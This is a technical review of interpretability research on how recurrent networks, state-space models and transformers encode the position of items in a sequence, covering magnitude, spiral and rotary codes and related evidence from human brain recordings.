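In an LSTM, the forget gate f sets how much old content to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the new content u to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state to output. All three lie between 0 and 1. A GRU uses a single gate for keeping and adding, so it can add new content only by discarding old content, whereas an LSTM can keep everything and still add. If an LSTM's forget gate stays near 1 while its input gate gradually closes, it produces a magnitude code.

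Momeni and colleagues joined h and c into one vector z of 256 numbers and isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtraction:

Δzᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁

For the third phoneme of "plant", Δz is the state after three phonemes minus the state after two. Under a pure magnitude code, Δz would shrink as the phoneme's position i grows, and a given phoneme's Δz would always point in the same direction.

The first prediction held, since Δz is largest for the first phoneme and gets smaller through the word. In three encoders with random, untrained weights it stays about the same size, so the decline comes from training. The second prediction failed because contributions of the same phoneme point in similar directions at neighbouring positions but are nearly orthogonal at distant ones. Direction still carries some information about phoneme identity, since consonants align with other consonants and vowels with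 other vowels, while the two groups are close to orthogonal.

But subtraction doesn't isolate a phoneme perfectly. By the first equation, the change in the cell state is iₜ ⊙ uₜ − (1 − fₜ) ⊙ cₜ₋₁, which includes whatever the network forgot at that step. The new content uₜ also depends on earlier phonemes, through the previous hidden state. So the direction might turn only because phonemes at different positions have different neighbours. Momeni and colleagues used interventions to test this possibility.

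### Three rules for editing a phoneme

To replace the phoneme at position p, they added a scaled difference of phoneme vectors to the encoder's final state, as in the GRU experiments:

z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

Three hypotheses about the code give three formulas for the scale φ(p):

- Onion: φ(p) = gγᵖ + βp + b, the formula that Csordás and colleagues used.
- Decay: φ(p) = s(p) = gγᵖ + b, with g positive and γ between 0 and 1, so that every entry falls steadily toward a baseline b.
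- Spiral: φ(p) = R(p)s(p), where R(p) groups the entries of the decaying scale into pairs and rotates pair i by the angle pωᵢ. Rotary position encoding in transformers uses the same construction.

Suppose the baseline is zero, the scale halves at each position and one pair turns by 90 degrees. Starting from (1, 1), decay alone gives (0.5, 0.5) and then (0.25, 0.25). The spiral gives (−0.5, 0.5) and then (−0.25, −0.25). The vectors have the same lengths in both cases, but the spiral's entries also change sign, which gives the decoder a second clue to position. Each pair has its own rotation speed ωᵢ, so the formula allows several wavelengths as well as several orders of magnitude.

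The rotation applies to the scale, not directly to the phoneme vector. This edit changes a phoneme difference of (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), whereas a true rotation would change it to (0, 0.5). If a phoneme vector's entries are similar in size, the edit still changes the angles between positions much as a rotation would. But the experiment tests only codes in which every entry of the state has its own damped wave, a narrower family than the word "spiral" suggests.

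### How well the edits work

The next table gives the share of edits after which the decoder produced exactly the intended word. Pseudowords are real words with one phoneme replaced at random. The network could repeat all the original and target words before any edit, so failures come from the edits. The subspace rows use DAS, which swaps learned subspaces between activations. Each subspace covers either one position (k = 1) or two neighbouring positions (k = 2).

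| Edit | Real word to pseudoword | Pseudoword to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces, k = 1 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| Subspaces, k = 2 | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

The spiral edit beats the onion edit most clearly when the target is a pseudoword. The two do about equally well on the first few phonemes, but the onion edit gets much worse from the fourth phoneme onward. By then the shrinking scale differs little between neighbouring positions, so a second signal helps most. The advantage disappears when both words are real. This may be because English words that differ in a single phoneme, such as "cat" and "bat", tend to be short, so these edits would seldom reach the late positions.

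Momeni and colleagues conclude that positions don't have separate subspaces. The scores of 0.000 and 0.102 support this, but the score of 0.568 between real words is too high to ignore. Their subspace test is also at a disadvantage compared with the additive edits, because it copies content from a third sequence whose other phonemes are random. The encoder therefore has to process sound combinations that were rare or absent in training.

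As a control, Momeni and colleagues added the rotation to each of the other two scales. This raised decay's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 but lowered onion's from 0.65 to 0.62. The spiral formula also has fewer parameters than the onion formula (896 against 1,024), so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better score. They suggest that the linear term in the onion formula already lets the direction drift, and that adding a rotation interferes with it.

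They also fitted scales that assume neither decay nor rotation. A "rank 1" scale uses one vector for all positions and multiplies it by a freely chosen number at each, which makes it a pure magnitude code with any schedule of sizes. A "rank 2" scale combines two such vectors freely, and so on. These single-run results are for pseudoword targets:

| Scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.635 |
| Onion | 0.650 |
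| Decay | 0.651 |
| Straight line, βp + b | 0.658 |
| Rank 2 | 0.723 |
| Spiral | 0.729 |
| Separate vector for each position | 0.773 |
| Rank 8 | 0.780 |

Rank 1 does worst, so no schedule of sizes along one fixed direction is enough. This is stronger evidence against a pure magnitude code than the comparison with the onion formula, which can also change direction. However, rank 2 does as well as the spiral without assuming a rotation, and a straight line does as well as exponential decay. The accuracies therefore show that the scale has to vary in at least two dimensions, but not that it rotates steadily. The better evidence for rotation is that the unconstrained scales also turn with position when PCA reduces them to their main directions. Fitting the spiral on early positions and testing it on later ones would be a stronger test, because a rank 2 scale gives no prediction for them.

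Momeni and colleagues argue that the benefit of rotation can't come from the surrounding phonemes, because the edit receives only the position and the two phonemes. The restricted input rules out effects of the particular word being edited. But typical neighbours also differ by position (a first phoneme has none before it), and a scale fitted to each position can capture such average differences.

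Accuracy was also higher when the target words resembled English more closely. For the spiral edit, it was 0.722 over all pseudowords, 0.743 when the targets had to follow English patterns of consonants and vowels, 0.772 when every pair of neighbouring phonemes had to occur in the training words, and 0.866 when every run of three did. Momeni and colleagues infer that the statistics of English shape the positional code. But those statistics may shape the decoder instead, since a decoder trained on English could turn a slightly wrong state into a familiar sequence more easily than into an unfamiliar one.

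Most of the code is in the cell state, c. In a test with a rank 8 scale, editing c alone worked almost as well as editing both vectors (0.888 against 0.899), while editing h alone never worked. The LSTM equations suggest how the direction turns. The forget gate can shrink an entry of the cell but can't change its sign, so sign changes have to happen when the network writes a phoneme, or writes it again later. Writing also has to depend on some position signal, as in the GRUs, but the experiments don't identify it.

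### Recordings from human auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in people. They used recordings from 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons and listened to 152 short sentences. They analyzed 59 electrodes that responded to speech, from 9 of the patients. All 59 were in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech sounds.

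For each phoneme, the researchers averaged the strength of fast activity (70 to 150 Hz) at every electrode, then subtracted the averages for the previous phoneme in the word. This gave 1,110 response changes, each a vector of 59 numbers. Changes later in the word tended to be smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between size and position. As in the network, the changes for two consonants or two vowels were more alike than those for a consonant and a vowel, but the effect was small.

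Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds evoke weaker responses, which could produce the same decline. To control for this, Momeni and colleagues divided the phonemes into four groups by how surprising each was given the start of its word. The size fell with position in every group, except that it rose at the fourth position in the most surprising group.

The strong response to the start of a sentence is a second possible confound. The researchers report that they excluded the first word of each sentence for this reason, along with the first phoneme of every word. But their data set is described as having 508 words and 1,618 phonemes, and removing one phoneme per word already leaves exactly 1,110. Either those totals already exclude the first words, or the analysis included them, in which case sentence onsets could account for part of the decline.

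The recordings don't test the spiral code, because testing for rotation would require many repetitions of the same phonemes at several positions. They are also correlational. Momeni and colleagues claim only that information about position is available in the size of the response, not that the brain uses it. A population of neurons that adapts after each word onset would show a similar decline whether or not it helps store the word.

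### Onion and spiral codes as compressed tensor products

Momeni and colleagues relate both codes to tensor product representations, a general scheme for binding that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. A *filler* vector represents the item and a *role* vector represents its place. The network stores every product of a filler entry and a role entry. For the filler (2, 3) and the role (1, 0.5), the products form a table with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 1.5). Adding the tables for all items stores the sequence. If the role vectors are orthogonal and have length one, multiplying the summed table by a role vector is a linear operation that returns that role's filler exactly.

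A separate-subspace code is a tensor product with the roles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each item gets its own column. But the full table for a filler and a role with 256 entries each would need 65,536 numbers. The edit formula multiplies φ(p) and the phoneme vector entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of the table, here (2, 1.5), and needs only as many numbers as the filler. In this sense, the onion and spiral codes are both compressed tensor products that differ only in their role vectors. In a pure magnitude code, all the roles are multiples of one vector, so even the full table would not allow a linear readout. Spiral roles point in different directions, which restores some of the separation between items.

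Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest GRUs encode position in magnitudes and their largest in separate subspaces. Momeni and colleagues propose to test whether the angle between positions grows toward 90 degrees as a network gets more capacity. If it does, the two codes would be ends of one range. After compression, though, orthogonal role vectors don't guarantee that two positions occupy strictly separate directions. That also requires that no entry be non-zero in both vectors. The largest GRUs come close to meeting this condition, because their gates freeze different entries at different steps.

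Nobody has tested whether recurrent networks trained on other tasks use the same code. All the results on words come from one trained network, so architecture, hidden size and language were not varied. The researchers expect that the same code won't appear everywhere.

### Memory organised by age

In the repeat task, position is counted from the start of the list, but other tasks depend on how long ago something happened. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*) trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on N-back tasks, in which a network receives a series of images and compares each with the one N steps earlier (N was 1, 2 or 3).

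They trained linear classifiers to read an object's category, identity or location from the network's activation at the step when the object appeared. The classifiers worked equally well on objects that had just appeared at other steps, but poorly on the same object once newer ones had arrived. The networks therefore write every new object into the same subspace and move it to another as it ages, rather than keeping each object in a fixed slot. A rotation describes each move well. This rotation is the same for all objects of the same age but differs from one move to the next, whereas in a spiral code every step adds the same angle.

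So rotation appears in both tasks, but it encodes different things. The word-repeating network uses one scale φ(p) for words of any length, so a phoneme's code depends on its distance from the start and doesn't have to change after the network writes it. In the N-back networks, an item's code depends on its distance from the present, so it has to keep changing. Lei and colleagues didn't test whether magnitude also encodes an item's age.

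A network can also shift stored items and keep them fully separate, if it has enough dimensions. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a theoretical solution to the repeat task that passes items around a ring of subspaces. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) built a network without gates that gives every time step its own block of eight dimensions and moves all blocks down by one at each step. It learned to recall ten symbols after a delay of 250 steps, which required 2,160 dimensions. Two ordinary designs of the same size failed. Dobson and Ragni found that in such designs, the effects of inputs at different times tend to align in a few shared directions. A magnitude code has to work within this kind of overlap, but they treat the overlap as an obstacle to learning. They leave the effect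 of gates to future work.

### Counting with a single cell

Some tasks need only a count, with no items bound to it. An LSTM can store the count in a single cell. It holds the forget and input gates at 1 and sets the new content to +1 or −1, so the cell's value goes up or down by one. Setting only the input gate to 0 keeps the count, and setting both gates to 0 resets it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can learn to count with individual cells. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten dimensions, to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. Individual LSTM cells rose during the a's and fell during the b's, and the network worked up to n = 256. It failed on longer strings because its gates were not exactly 1, so small errors built up. The GRU had no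 clear counting cells and already accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39.

Checking whether brackets are balanced requires a count that can rise and fall any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that a single LSTM unit can learn to do this. In a network with eight cells trained on six kinds of bracket, each balanced independently, six of the cells tracked the six counts. On this six-bracket task, median accuracy on strings longer than any in training was 98% for LSTMs and 85% for GRUs.

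GRUs count less well than LSTMs because their update averages an entry's old value with new content between −1 and 1. The entry stays in that range, so a growing count has to fit inside it. A GRU also has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values to count, while an LSTM can count with its gates at their limits, which are easy to learn and maintain. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) confirmed the difference in experiments. Korsky and Berwick proved in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) that GRUs with finite precision can do no more than finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and so can't count without limit.

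Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could still count by dividing an entry by a constant at every symbol. With a constant of 2, the count n becomes 2⁻ⁿ, which is a magnitude code. By n = 40 the value is below one trillionth, so neighbouring counts would be hard for later layers to distinguish. The GRU's gates also never multiply by more than 1, so the network couldn't reverse the division and would need a second entry to count down.

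The LSTM counter is a linear code that represents one number along one axis, but it doesn't solve binding. In another of Suzgun and colleagues' tasks, brackets of two kinds have to close in the right order, so a network must keep track of which kind it opened at each depth. Every network failed on long strings in this task, with median accuracies of 0.2% or less.

Theorists had long known that a network could store such a stack in magnitudes. Weiss and colleagues describe a construction that pushes a zero onto a stack by replacing a number g with g/4 + 1/4. Everything already stored shrinks by a factor of four, so the newest item is the largest, the reverse of the order in the repeat task. 32-bit precision runs out after about 15 pushes. Weiss and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce such carefully arranged solutions. Training later produced a related one in the small GRUs,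 though only for lists of up to nine tokens.

### State-space models

State-space models have brought recurrence back into large language models, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with these models in mind. But as of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test for a magnitude or spiral code in a trained state-space model. Work on Mamba models, the best-known language models of this type, has addressed other questions. For example, *LaTIM* (2025) measures how much each token influences later ones.

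The equations do make such codes plausible. In its simplest form, a state-space layer computes

hₖ = Λhₖ₋₁ + Buₖ

where uₖ is the input and Λ multiplies each entry of the state by its own constant λ. After j further steps, an input's contribution has been multiplied by λʲ. If λ is a real number between 0 and 1, older inputs are smaller. If it is complex, they also rotate.

Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, worked out when a linear decoder can recover the inputs from the final state. In principle, the state needs only as many entries as there are inputs, all with different constants, but real constants make the recovery very sensitive to noise. For example, with two inputs and the constants 0.9 and 0.8, the entries hold 0.9u₁ + u₂ and 0.8u₁ + u₂. These differ by only 0.1u₁, so recovering u₁ means multiplying the difference,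 and any noise in it, by ten. With the constants 1 and −1 (a half turn), the entries are u₁ + u₂ and −u₁ + u₂, which differ by 2u₁. For real constants the sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of entries, but suitable rotations remove the problem.

This gives an independent reason why rotation might help a network whose stored items shrink. Orvieto and colleagues also trained decoders to reconstruct images that a state-space layer had read as long sequences. Non-linear decoders did surprisingly well on small states, while a linear decoder did best on the largest, with 1,024 entries. The GRU results depend similarly on size, but the comparison is loose because images, unlike random symbols, can be compressed.

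Recent Mamba designs differ much as the onion and spiral codes do. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), each head (parallel unit) of Mamba-2 multiplies its whole state by one number per step, which changes the state's size but not its direction. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of entries in the state by an angle that depends on the input. *Mamba-3* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to a layer that rotates the vectors used to write to and read from the state, instead of the state itself.

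Despite the resemblance, trained Mamba models may not mark position this way. Decay during storage leaves the oldest token with the smallest magnitude, while the GRUs and the word-repeating LSTM give the first token the largest. A Mamba model could also make the first token the largest, because a smaller step size both preserves more of the old state and writes the new token more weakly, much like a closing GRU gate. Researchers could test this by training a small Mamba model on the repeat task and applying the additive edits and the peeling probe to its state.

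## How do transformers represent a token's index in the sequence?

A recurrent network takes in order by reading tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes all tokens in parallel and combines them by *attention*. An attention head uses each token's activation to compute three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The inner product of token i's query with token j's key is a score. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to token i's residual stream. None of these steps depends on a token's position. Language models also have a *causal mask*, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. The mask provides some information about order, but most designers also supply an explicit position signal.

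A wave-like pattern in a model's activations may be the position signal its designers put there. To find out what training produces, one has to look at models whose designers didn't fix the format of position information, or at activations that the designers' signal doesn't reach directly.

### Sines and cosines at the input

The original transformer of 2017 adds a fixed vector to the embedding of each token (the vector that represents the token at the input). For position i and a vector of d numbers, *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) gives the formula as

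PE(i, 2j) = sin(i / 10000^(2j/d))

PE(i, 2j+1) = cos(i / 10000^(2j/d))

Each value of j gives one sine and cosine pair. The first pair repeats every 2π (about 6.3) tokens, and the last roughly every 60,000. With d = 512, there are 256 wavelengths, each about 3.7% longer than the one before.

As in the sine and cosine code for counts, a fixed step rotates every pair by a fixed angle. If a pair turns by ω per token, the school formulas for sums of angles give, for a move of r tokens,

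cos ω(i + r) = cos ωr · cos ωi − sin ωr · sin ωi

sin ω(i + r) = sin ωr · cos ωi + cos ωr · sin ωi

The multipliers cos ωr and sin ωr don't depend on the position i. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves the result for the whole encoding, using a matrix with one small rotation block per sine-cosine pair. A head can therefore find the token three places back from anywhere in the text by applying the same rotation to every query and matching the result against the keys.

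How well this works depends on how much better the right key matches than its neighbours do. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, worked out the margin for a sequence of length T and an encoding with A pairs, in which pair a has the angle t/T^(a/A) at position t. The inner product of a position with itself is A. With any other position, it is at most

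A − 1/(3T^(2/A))

For T = 1,000, one pair and seven pairs compare as follows:

| | One pair (A = 1) | Seven pairs (A = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed gap in similarity | 0.00000033 | 0.046 |
| Actual gap between neighbours | 0.0000005 | 0.080 |
| Factor needed to favour a token over its neighbour by 2.7 to 1 | 2,000,000 | 13 |

The last row matters because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. A head can turn a tiny difference into a large ratio only by multiplying it by a huge number, which requires huge weights in the network. Part of the improvement comes from the longer vector, since seven pairs have a self-similarity of 7 instead of 1. After dividing by 7 to correct for this, the guaranteed gap is still about 20,000 times larger than with one pair.

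A single wave must be slow enough not to repeat within the sequence, so it hardly changes from one token to the next. Even a wave with a period of exactly 1,000, which spreads the positions around the whole circle, has a gap of only 0.00002 between neighbours. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) also derives a guaranteed gap for one wavelength, which likewise shrinks with the square of the length.

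Several waves remove the conflict because each can cover a different range of distances. In the seven-pair encoding, the fastest pair turns by 0.37 radians per token, and each further pair turns 2.7 times more slowly. The slowest pair turns by at most 1 radian over the whole sequence, so it never completes a full turn. If it separates two positions by less than 0.37 radians, the next faster pair separates them by less than 1 radian, so that pair doesn't complete a full turn between them either. The same reasoning applies to each faster pair, up to the fastest, which separates even neighbours by 0.37 radians. So for any two positions, at least one pair differs by at least 0.37 radians. Kong and colleagues show that if the number of pairs grows with the logarithm of T, the gap stops shrinking as sequences get longer.

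*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) used PCA on a small translation model and found a helix in the encoder's position information and another in the second layer of decoder attention. Sine and cosine pairs already trace circles, so a helix later in the network is weak evidence that training favours helices.

### Position vectors that training produces

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, leaves the format open. As *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes it, the model starts from the sum

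xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and pᵢ is a trainable vector for position i. There are 1,024 such vectors, and training may set each of them independently. The architecture doesn't require p₄₁ to resemble p₄₂.

GPT-2's position embeddings form a smooth curve. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to them and found a helix, which combines a steady drift along one axis with a rotation around it. This is a much simpler code than the sinusoidal encoding, which has hundreds of wavelengths. But PCA can make smooth curves look more wave-like than they are, so the plot alone isn't enough to determine how many wavelengths the embeddings contain.

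*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports later measurements on GPT-2 small that also show a curve with few dimensions. For positions 8 to 191, ten directions contain 99.8% of the variation between position vectors, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variation, is 2.0. These positions are less than a fifth of the total, a range short enough that a slowly turning helix would look like an arc.

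Researchers have also found single neurons and sparse features that encode position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models that also learn a vector for each position. They found neurons that respond to position and hardly at all to the text. Some are active over a band of positions, and the activity of others rises and falls periodically. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) found sparse features in GPT-2 small that are active on bands of positions.

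A smooth curve can explain both neurons that respond to a single band of positions and neurons that respond to bands at regular intervals. A typical neuron is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so it responds wherever the position curve lies on one side of a flat boundary. An arc can cross to that side once, producing one band, while a helix can cross once per turn, producing regularly spaced bands. Neurons or features with separate bands may therefore be responding to different parts of one curve, even if they look like a separate code for each range of positions.

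The first position is an exception to the smooth pattern. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, called an *attention sink*, when no other token is relevant to their function. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces this to the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to all its queries. In layers 4 to 11, the first position's contribution to the key points in roughly the same direction as this bias, while the contributions of other positions tend to point away from it. The first position therefore gets a high attention score for every query, whatever the query's token. This gives the network a constant reference point, which some heads use to encode position in a new form.

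### Heads that rewrite the position curve

Adler and colleagues came across these heads while studying average attention. For each head, they estimated how much one type of token attends to another on average over a large body of text, then looked for heads whose attention departs from this average. Five such heads in GPT-2 small were positional, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, counting layers from 0.

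One analysis separated position from word identity by taking an attention head's output at each occurrence of a token and subtracting the head's mean output for that type of token. A smooth function of position fitted to the remaining variation explains 90% to 99% of it. This figure covers only variation within a token type, so it doesn't mean that the whole output is positional.

The heads could simply be amplifying the position vector that is already in the residual stream. In that case their output would lie in the same directions. The next table shows how little of it does:

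| Head | Attends mainly to | Share of positional output in the ten original directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 2 | nearby tokens | 5.0% |
| Layer 1, head 10 | tokens at widely varying distances | 7.1% |
| Layer 1, head 3 | start-of-text marker | 2.3% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | start-of-text marker | 0.2% |
| Layer 2, head 7 | start-of-text marker | 18.8% |

Ten random directions out of 768 would contain about 1.3%. The new output is also 0.97 to 1.90 times as large as the original position code, so the heads write a second copy of the position curve in mostly new directions. Two directions hold 97% to 98% of each head's positional output. The coefficient rises or falls steadily with position along one and traces an arc along the other, so the copy is similar in shape to the original. Heads 2 and 10 of layer 1 largely share their directions, while some other pairs of heads barely overlap.

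Adler and colleagues also checked that the heads write the token's own position, not its distance from the token they attend to. Head 2 of layer 1 nearly always attends one or two tokens back, so a code for distance would be almost constant, but a linear function of the position embedding explains 67% of the variation in the head's output. Head 10 attends over widely varying distances. Distance explains 26% of the variation in its output, the position embedding explains 66%, and the two together explain no more than the embedding alone.

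For the three heads that attend to the start marker, the marker's value vector is the same for every query, so the position can't come from what they read there. It comes from how much attention they give it. Let a(p) be the share of attention on the marker at position p, and v the marker's value vector. The head then outputs

a(p)v + contributions from other tokens

The query contains the position embedding, so a(p) changes smoothly with p. A linear function of the position embedding predicts a(p) with R² = 0.996 in head 3 of layer 1, and with R² = 0.935 and 0.911 in the other two heads. Each head uses position to scale a constant vector. The remaining attention is spread over nearby tokens, and it also shifts with position and produces the rest of the pattern.

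Adler and colleagues conclude that this is not a magnitude code, although it looks like one. The size of the positional output correlates little with position, because the main coefficient runs from positive through zero to negative. However, they measure that size after subtracting the head's average output. Before the subtraction, the marker's contribution a(p)v always points the same way and changes only in size. When one number on one axis encodes position, whether it looks like a magnitude or a coordinate depends only on where one puts zero. The term "magnitude code" was more informative for the small GRUs, where differences in size kept several stored tokens apart.

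Finally, the researchers tested whether later layers use the new copy. They left the original position embedding in place and removed a 20-dimensional subspace from the five heads' outputs. This subspace contains 88% of the variation in the heads' combined positional output. The next-token loss rose by 0.0117 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1.2% on average. Removing the same subspace from other layer-1 heads raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, but those heads write little into the subspace anyway. Removing a random subspace of the same size is a stricter control, and it raised the loss by 0.0011 nats, about a tenth as much as removing the real one.

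The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats) and not at all for tokens that continue a word. The attention patterns of layer-2 heads changed most. These results suggest that later heads read the copy, although projecting out a subspace also removes any constant output the heads had there. Replacing the removed part with its average would show how much of the effect comes from losing position information. Adler and colleagues suggest that the copies are cleaner than the original because they contain little information about word identity.

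### Rotary encoding

Most recent open language models don't add position vectors. They use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which leaves the residual stream alone and rotates queries and keys just before a head compares them. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give the standard formula. The matrix R(m) works like the rotation in the spiral code and turns pair i of a query or key at position m by the angle mθᵢ, with

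θᵢ = base^(−2i/d)

where d is the size of the query. With a base of 10,000, the wavelengths span the same range as in the sinusoidal encoding. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score is

⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = ⟨q, R(n − m)k⟩

because rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves their inner product unchanged. Only the distance n − m remains. If q and k stay the same, positions 50 and 47 give the same score as positions 1,050 and 1,047.

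A rotary model has some access to absolute position, a token's index counted from the start, although this formula alone suggests otherwise. In the first layer, it has almost no access. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compared activations across 64 repetitions of the same input, spaced 2,048 tokens apart. The embeddings and the queries before rotation were identical in every repetition, but differences appeared after the rotation and grew through the layers, eventually reaching the model's output.

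The causal mask gives a transformer one way to represent absolute position. If an attention head scores all available tokens equally, the t-th token gives each of them a weight of 1/t. If the first token is a start marker with a distinctive value vector, the head writes that vector, scaled by 1/t, into the activation at position t. The output then encodes the index even though the scores contain no position information. A similar effect occurs whenever the scores depend only on distance, because later tokens divide their attention among more predecessors.

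### Models with no position encoding

A language model can use the same method even if its designers supply no position signal. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of such a model can recover every absolute position, given a start marker and a causal mask. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Ruscio and colleagues credit Haviv and colleagues with evidence that trained models can solve sequence tasks without position encoding.

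A signal of size 1/t distinguishes early positions much better than late ones. It differs by 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, but by only about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. The network could sharpen the signal or combine several heads, but the difference between neighboring positions keeps shrinking as the text gets longer. Without a mask or position encoding, a transformer lacks even this signal and can't tell one order of the same tokens from another.

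### How absolute position appears in rotary models

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much attention scores depend on absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, all of which use rotary encoding. They first predicted the scores from distance alone, with a free value for each distance so that the baseline could fit any wave pattern. They then added the absolute positions of the query and key. The extra information explained only 1.2% to 1.8% of the variation in scores on average, but 25% to 31% among the first five query positions. In Llama, the effect was about the same on random tokens as on normal text, so the content of the text doesn't explain it.

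The effect has been attributed partly to the mask and partly to position-dependent content in the residual stream. Switching off the mask in a trained model was meant to separate the two, but the evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In Mistral, one analysis found that 12% of the effect remained overall, while another found that 50% to 90% remained at each layer. No average of the layers can give 12%. The attention scores are also taken before the softmax, so the mask can influence them only through what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

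Part of the position signal comes from the first token, as in GPT-2. Under a causal mask, this token can attend only to itself, so later tokens don't affect its activation at any layer. When the first token is a start marker, its activation is the same for every input, and in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral it is about 14 times as large as a typical activation. In a Llama model without the mask, replacing the marker's embedding with that of a random token removed 40% of the effect that remained in the first five positions. Moving the start marker to position 8 moved the strong attention with it, so the attention sink in these models depends mainly on the token itself, whereas in GPT-2 it depends on the position vector.

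Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether a single direction encodes position. In the smallest Llama model, they removed the direction in one layer's residual stream that best predicts the index. The effect fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they switched off 52 random heads. The 3% drop is weak evidence against a single axis for position, since a curve that bends through several dimensions would mostly remain after one of them was removed. But they estimate that the residual stream accounts for only 18% of the effect in this model, so removing all positional information from the activations could not have reduced it much further.

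Image models are a useful comparison because they have no causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) examined models that divide an image into patches and rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a patch's row and column. In all four rotary models, removing every rotation reduced position probes to chance, so the models had no other source of position. With the rotations in place, the models could recover absolute position from the edge of the image, which is a fixed reference like a start marker in text. Later layers could also rebuild position when the early layers had to work without rotations, so position that a probe finds late in a network may not have been carried from the start.

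### Are there several wavelengths in what the models learn?

Rotary models have many wavelengths by design, and their heads may learn to use them selectively. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2024), in *Beyond Position*, compared attention heads across model sizes, architectures and stages of training, and report that heads in rotary models come to behave like *wavelets*. A wavelet is a short burst of a wave, so it has both a scale and a location, while a sine wave has a scale but extends over the whole sequence. On their account, some heads process fine detail over short stretches of text and others process coarser patterns over longer ones. They found this behaviour only in rotary models and argue that it compensates for limitations of the encoding.

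This is evidence that heads compare tokens at several scales of distance, but they could do so without writing any periodic code for absolute position into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, which learned its position vectors without a prescribed format, both the original vectors and the copies that heads make of them vary mainly in two dimensions, at least over the first 200 or so positions.

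## How does a language model count the characters in a line?

Breaking lines at a fixed width requires counting characters, and a token's index doesn't give that count because tokens differ in length. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models, does this. They traced the count from the lengths of individual tokens to the decision to start a new line.

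### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them can predict the next token better if it can estimate where a line will end. Even very small language models learn to do this. The main example in the study is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should output a newline first. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

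To get both versions right, the model has to estimate the number of characters on the current line, the limit, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it hasn't produced yet. The input doesn't include any of these numbers. The model receives each token as an integer that identifies a vocabulary entry, and the integer for "called" doesn't indicate that the word has six letters.

The limit is also implicit. Each completed line gives a lower bound, because the line fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. The two lines before the unfinished one have 49 and 47 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "the", to the first would have made it 53 characters long, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52.

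Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on a varied collection of prose. They replaced the original newlines with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, moving each break back to the nearest word boundary. The model adapted to every width by the third line, predicting newlines in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features and a curve

The character count at each token includes the token's own characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Either a straight line or a curve that moves steadily in one direction would allow this accuracy.

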